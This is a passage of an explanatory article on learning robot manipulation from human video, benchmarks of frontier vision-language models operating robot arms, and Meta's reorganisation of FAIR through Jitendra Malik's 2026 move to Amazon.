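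The reconstruction shows where the object went but not how a robot should hold it. A robot's fingers differ from a person's in length and joints, and video does not record forces. The second half of the method therefore tries many variations of the robot hand's movement in a physics simulator, favoring those that make the object follow its path in the video.

The previous best method succeeded on 25 percent of 655 reconstructed clips, and the new one on 71 percent. Most of the gain came from letting the simulator hold the object still at the start while the hand found a grip, which by itself raised success to 66 percent. The researchers also applied random pushes to discourage precarious grips, and penalized the hand for missing the moment to pick something up or put it down. The standard for success was fairly loose, requiring the object to stay, on average, within 10 cm and about 29 degrees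 of its intended path.

Paliwal and colleagues ended up with 500 movements that people had checked, just over half from internet videos. They ran ten of these, including whisking, hammering and erasing, on a real pair of robot arms after aligning the starting positions by hand. The runs show that the movements are physically possible, but they did not test how well a robot trained on such data would cope with an object or a kitchen it had never seen, which Malik's plan ultimately depends on.

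The supply of usable data was also smaller than it looked. The team took 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection that others had already filtered for hands touching objects. Only 187 showed meaningful handling, and 83, about 4 percent of the 2,000, passed the quality check for reconstruction. The internet has enough video to make up for a low yield, but someone has to find the usable clips.

The method's other weakness is contact. The simulator supplies forces, but no one measured the real ones, and with a single camera it is hard to tell whether a finger is touching an object or passing in front of it. The method also assumes rigid objects and ignores the rest of the scene, so it could not learn to fold a towel or avoid a shelf.

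Other groups get robot training data from human video without reconstructing the object. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes Phantom, which removes the human arm from a video and draws a robot in its place. Robots trained this way, with no robot data, succeeded up to 92 percent of the time on tasks such as sweeping and insertion. Human video can also train vision-language-action models (VLAs). One of these, EgoVLA, learns to predict wrist and hand movements from egocentric video and then needs only a few robot demonstrations. Malik's approach differs in that it includes an intermediate step, an explicit 3D motion that a simulator can test against physics before a robot tries it.

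### General models at the controls

If language and images teach a model enough about the physical world, the best general models should be able to operate a robot. Huang, Zhao and colleagues tested ten of these models on 1,000 cases in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026). Some cases were questions about a scene, such as which of two objects is nearer. In 157 planning tasks the model had to complete a household, navigation or scientific procedure, and in 182 manipulation tasks it had to control a robot arm or gripper. The models received each test's usual images and controls, with no extra vision or control software. The table gives success rates for five of the models.

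| Model | Spatial questions | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI's Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Anthropic's Fable | 62.0% | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Alibaba's Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |

Qwen-Max answered spatial questions about as well as Astra but completed less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks. Evidently, a model can be good at locating objects without being good at moving them, as Malik would expect.

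Many of the failures involved contact. In one task, a DeepSeek model brought the gripper within 2.8 mm of its target point above a ball but never grasped the ball. Opus 5.5 could pick up a cube and stack it on another, but failed to insert a peg or plug in a charger, which had to be within 5 mm and about 11 degrees of the correct position and angle. Long tasks were also difficult. In ten attempts at a sequence of five goals, Fable usually reached the first but never the third, while Astra reached the third seven times.

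Some failures had nothing to do with physics. Qwen-Max produced faulty code in 103 of its 200 turns on those sequences, mostly because of syntax errors, so its score understates how well it could interpret the scene. Each model also had only one attempt at each manipulation task, and the order at the top depends on the mix of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon overtakes Opus 5.5 if every source of tasks counts equally. Nearly 48 percent is too low for a robot people could rely on, but it is high for a general-purpose model and far higher than one would expect from the phrase "castles in the air".

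Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, take the opposite position to Malik's. They showed physical scenes on screen to an agent that operates ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard, and entered it in four competitions at a computer vision conference. It came first at marking the part of an object a person would need to touch, such as a drawer handle, second at picking out moving objects in video, and third and sixth in two navigation contests. Specialist programs outlined the objects once the agent had clicked on them. The results support the claim for perception and navigation, but none of the contests required a robot to grasp anything, so they did not test the problem Malik considers hardest.

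A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to it. Aggarwal and Welleck trained an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen3.5, and a leading VLA, π0.5, on the same 1,000 demonstrations of two gift-box tasks with a pair of simulated robot arms. The ordinary model wrote its actions as text and succeeded in 56 percent of 1,000 new attempts, against 59 percent for the VLA. The result suggests that a general model can be a foundation for robotics in Stanford's modest sense, at least for two arms in a simulator. It doesn't show that language is enough, because both models had to learn from demonstrations of movement. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that a humanoid, with many more motors, would need a more compact way of writing its actions.

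## Meta's turn to language models and Malik's departure, 2022 to 2026

Malik stayed at Meta for more than four years after he called language models "castles in the air". During that time the company made these models the center of its AI work, reorganized FAIR repeatedly, and lost Pesenti, Pineau and LeCun, who had all led the lab or the AI group around it. But FAIR's robotics research continued, and by 2025 Malik was a vice president in charge of it.

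### A lab in the headset division

In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organization. Meta (2022) explained that Pesenti, who had led the organization since 2018, had concluded that a central group found it hard to work closely enough with the company's products. Product groups took over the teams that worked on recommendations, advertising and user protection. FAIR moved to Reality Labs Research, part of the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Meta kept Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun in charge of FAIR and said that its mission would "remain unchanged". Pesenti left that month.

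The announcement did not mention robots, but Reality Labs was a reasonable place for Malik's kind of research. The camera in smart glasses records roughly what the wearer sees, so software for the glasses has to solve some of the problems posed in Ego4D. The robotics work continued after the move, and VC-1, GOAT and NeuralFeels all came out in 2023.

### Llama and the product group

Llama, another FAIR project from that year, did more to change the lab's position. FAIR released this family of large language models to outside researchers in February 2023. Within days, Zuckerberg announced a separate product group for generative AI. That group took over the later versions of Llama, so FAIR no longer controlled Meta's best-known line of models.

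The two organizations did not work together much. FAIR gave its staff something like academic independence, and The American Bazaar reported that relatively little of its research had reached Meta's AI division. That independence probably helped the roboticists, because they could work on a machine that found a potted plant in a rented home even though it did nothing for Facebook or Instagram. But it also kept them away from the work that mattered most to Zuckerberg.

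FAIR projects could combine language models and robots. GOAT, for example, used a language model only to help with written requests, a small role that is compatible with Malik's criticism.

Meta then tried to bring FAIR closer to its products. Pineau had led the lab under the company's product chief since early 2023, according to the South China Morning Post. Channels TV reported that Meta restructured its AI teams again in 2024 to integrate FAIR further. By early 2025 Zuckerberg planned to spend up to $65 billion that year on AI and related projects, and the company wanted its chatbot to reach a billion users.

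Pineau announced her resignation at the start of April 2025 and left at the end of May. In her farewell post, which TipRanks quoted, she named some of the projects that dozens of Meta's teams had used to build better products. They included PyTorch, Llama and SAM (a program that outlines objects in images). None was a robot project, but Meta had no household robot for such work to improve.

Yet Malik had recently been promoted. In October 2024 he was still a part-time research director. HKU Engineering's *William Mong Distinguished Lecture* (2025), an account of a talk he gave in Hong Kong on March 26, 2025, calls him vice president of robotics research at FAIR. The talk covered humanoids that could walk over difficult ground, robots that could find objects in unfamiliar places, and hands trained in simulation. His new title suggests that Meta still valued this research, but it doesn't show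 how many people or computers he had for it.

### What to leave to language models

Three months later, *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) set out how a group of Meta researchers thought language models, robots and the company's other devices fit together. The paper describes a research program rather than a single experiment. Its 21 authors include Arjun Majumdar, a joint first author of the VC-1 study, and Malik, who is listed last.

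They use "embodied" broadly, for any agent with a visual, virtual or physical form through which it can perceive its surroundings and act. A chatbot that exists only on a web page does not count, and neither does a robot that a person steers remotely, because it lacks autonomy. The three types of agent that count are avatars, wearable devices and robots.

Smart glasses are the odd case, since they have no limbs, but Fung and colleagues include them because the wearer supplies the body. The glasses might watch someone assemble a shelf and suggest the next step, while the wearer does the physical work. Including them makes robotics part of the same program as a product that Meta already sold. It also weakens the idea of embodiment that Malik had defended in 2021, in which an agent learns by acting and sensing the result. Glasses can observe what happens after they give advice, but they can't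 sense the weight of the shelf as the wearer lifts it.

The paper credits language models with much of the recent progress. They understand and produce language well and can do tasks they were not specifically trained for. Developers had already used them to hold conversations, interpret what a camera sees and write plans for robots to carry out. Fung and colleagues accept their use for conversation but doubt their use for planning. They argue that a model trained to predict the next word or pixel has to keep track of a great deal of detail, yet may miss the information it needs for planning. In their tests, language models and image-generating models planned badly. Models that combined vision and language did better but still made up steps.

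For planning they propose a world model, a component that predicts how the world will change. In its simplest form:

next state = f(current state, action)

The state might be the positions of a cup and a robot's hand, and the action a movement of the arm. Before moving, the robot can run several sequences of actions through the model and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. The formula doesn't specify what a state contains. A model that predicts every pixel has to reproduce the pattern on the curtains, while one that predicts a more compact description can ignore the curtains and track the cup.

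Fung and colleagues divide physical planning into two levels, movements and longer sequences of actions. Making coffee requires both, because the robot has to know to put out the cup before pouring the coffee and also how to close its fingers on the handle. They add a "mental" world model, which represents what a user knows and wants. A tutor running on smart glasses would need one to help a student with a math problem without simply giving the answer. The other parts of the design are memory, perception and control.

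Some teams at Meta were testing world models based on JEPA, a design LeCun had championed that predicts compact descriptions instead of pixels. Others were training vision-language models to guess a person's goal directly from what their smart glasses recorded.

Robots are the third type of agent in the paper, after avatars and wearables. Some of the avatar work deals with faces and conversation, and Meta had collected more than 4,000 hours of people interacting in pairs to train the avatars. Other avatar work is close to robotics, such as Meta Motivo, a model that controls a humanoid body in a physics simulator and can reach a given pose or follow a given motion. Fung and colleagues want general-purpose robots that can do many tasks in new places, using touch and force sensors as well as cameras. They expect such robots to help with labor shortages.

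In 2026 tests by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's Astra did well at planning but much worse at manipulation. The planning result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are poorly suited to planning. A separate world model may still prove cheaper or more reliable, but the need for one is now clearer for controlling movement than for deciding what to do next.

### Superintelligence Labs

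eWeek's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist to Exit and Launch Startup* described the performance of Meta's language model Llama 4 as underwhelming. On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg put FAIR, the foundation model teams, the AI product teams and a new lab for developing the next generation of models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, led the division. Zuckerberg wrote in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that superintelligence was "coming into sight".

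In August Wang split the division into four groups. TBD Lab would train the largest models, two others would handle products and infrastructure, and the fourth was FAIR. According to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, Rob Fergus and LeCun led FAIR, which was meant to be an "innovation engine" for the other groups. Its ideas were to go directly into TBD Lab's training runs. LeCun now reported to Wang, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*.

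This was a larger change than the 2022 move. LeCun had promised researchers in 2018 that they could control their own agenda, and Meta had kept FAIR's mission the same when it moved the lab to Reality Labs. Now FAIR's research was also meant to serve TBD Lab, which trained very large models. Some of the embodied research could still be useful there, since work on video might improve a model that handles images as well as text, but TBD Lab had a less obvious use for a better controller for a robot's legs.

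Meta laid off staff in October, including some at FAIR. On November 19, LeCun told employees that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company, according to a memo obtained by Bloomberg News (*Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025). The company's aim was systems that understand the physical world, reason, plan complex actions and have lasting memory, according to Tech World BD's *Meta’s chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to quit, plans AMI startup* (2025). LeCun called this research Advanced Machine Intelligence, the same name Pineau had used for her group's goal in her farewell post. Meta planned to be a partner in the company. Pascale Fung, first author on the embodied agents paper, later joined it too, according to a new colleague's post in French Tech Journal.

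LeCun and Malik both think that text alone teaches a machine too little about the physical world, but their objections differ. LeCun objects mainly to what language models are trained to predict. He wants world models that learn from video and spatial data, as Tom's Hardware explained, and favors designs that leave out unpredictable detail. Malik objects mainly to language models' lack of physical experience, such as moving and touching things. This difference affects what each would build. VC-1, which Malik worked on, learned by filling in missing parts of images, a form of the pixel prediction that LeCun wants to avoid. The physics simulator that Malik calls a world model uses laws of motion that people wrote down, whereas LeCun wants a machine to learn how the world behaves. A program that predicted video extremely well would largely meet LeCun's objection, but Malik could still object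 that it had no experience of handling objects.

### Two robotics groups and a move to Amazon

In 2025 Meta formed a robotics group outside FAIR, within Reality Labs, according to Humanoid Guide's *Meta humanoid robotics push deepens with ARI AI startup deal*. The group, Meta Robotics Studio, builds hardware and software for humanoid robots. Malik's colleagues at FAIR had mostly studied how robots learn, using machines made by other companies, and had published their findings. The Studio was meant to develop humanoid technology for Meta itself. Meta could invest heavily in the Studio while giving less priority to open-ended research, so the Studio's growth is weak evidence of how FAIR's roboticists were doing.

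Malik, then Meta's vice president for robotics research, announced his resignation around the beginning of January 2026. He joined Amazon's Frontier AI and Robotics lab as a vice president and distinguished scientist, and was using that title by his Carnegie Mellon talk on February 13. His announcement came less than two months after LeCun announced his own departure, but the timing does not show that one departure caused the other.

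Meta kept working on robot learning after he left. On May 1 it bought Assured Robot Intelligence, a startup with about 20 employees developing AI models for robots. Bloomberg's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026) reported that the team, including the co-founders Lerrel Pinto and Xiaolong Wang, would join Superintelligence Labs and work closely with the Robotics Studio. eWeek's *Meta Buys Robotics Startup ARI in Push Toward ‘Physical AGI’* added that Meta expected them to strengthen its work on robot control. The deal put robot learning in the same division as the language models. A group building humanoids was ready to use the results, which gave the team a more direct route to a Meta robot than earlier researchers at FAIR had.

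### Meta and Amazon after the move

Meta's language models also recovered somewhat. Muse Spark came out of Wang's first year, and Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called it the company's most credible model yet.

In June 2026 Meta hired Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist known for her work on security, as vice president of AI research, a title Pineau had held. She came with Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, her co-founders at the startup Virtue AI. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to improve the security of its AI agents. Song's priorities were broader. *'The goal is not to replace humans'* (Hale, 2026) reported that she saw "economically valuable" agents as the next frontier, considered many benchmarks irrelevant, and wanted AI to add to what people can do. This was a more commercial standard than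 the one LeCun described when Malik arrived. A robot that reliably cleared tables would meet it, but much of the work on navigation and touch would have had trouble meeting it at the time.

Amazon has a more immediate use for robots, since machines already move goods around its warehouses. Fortune (2025) reported in December 2025, shortly before Malik joined Amazon, that the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, his colleague at Berkeley, would lead research on the company's most advanced general models. A year later Amazon announced its own robot model, FAR-1.
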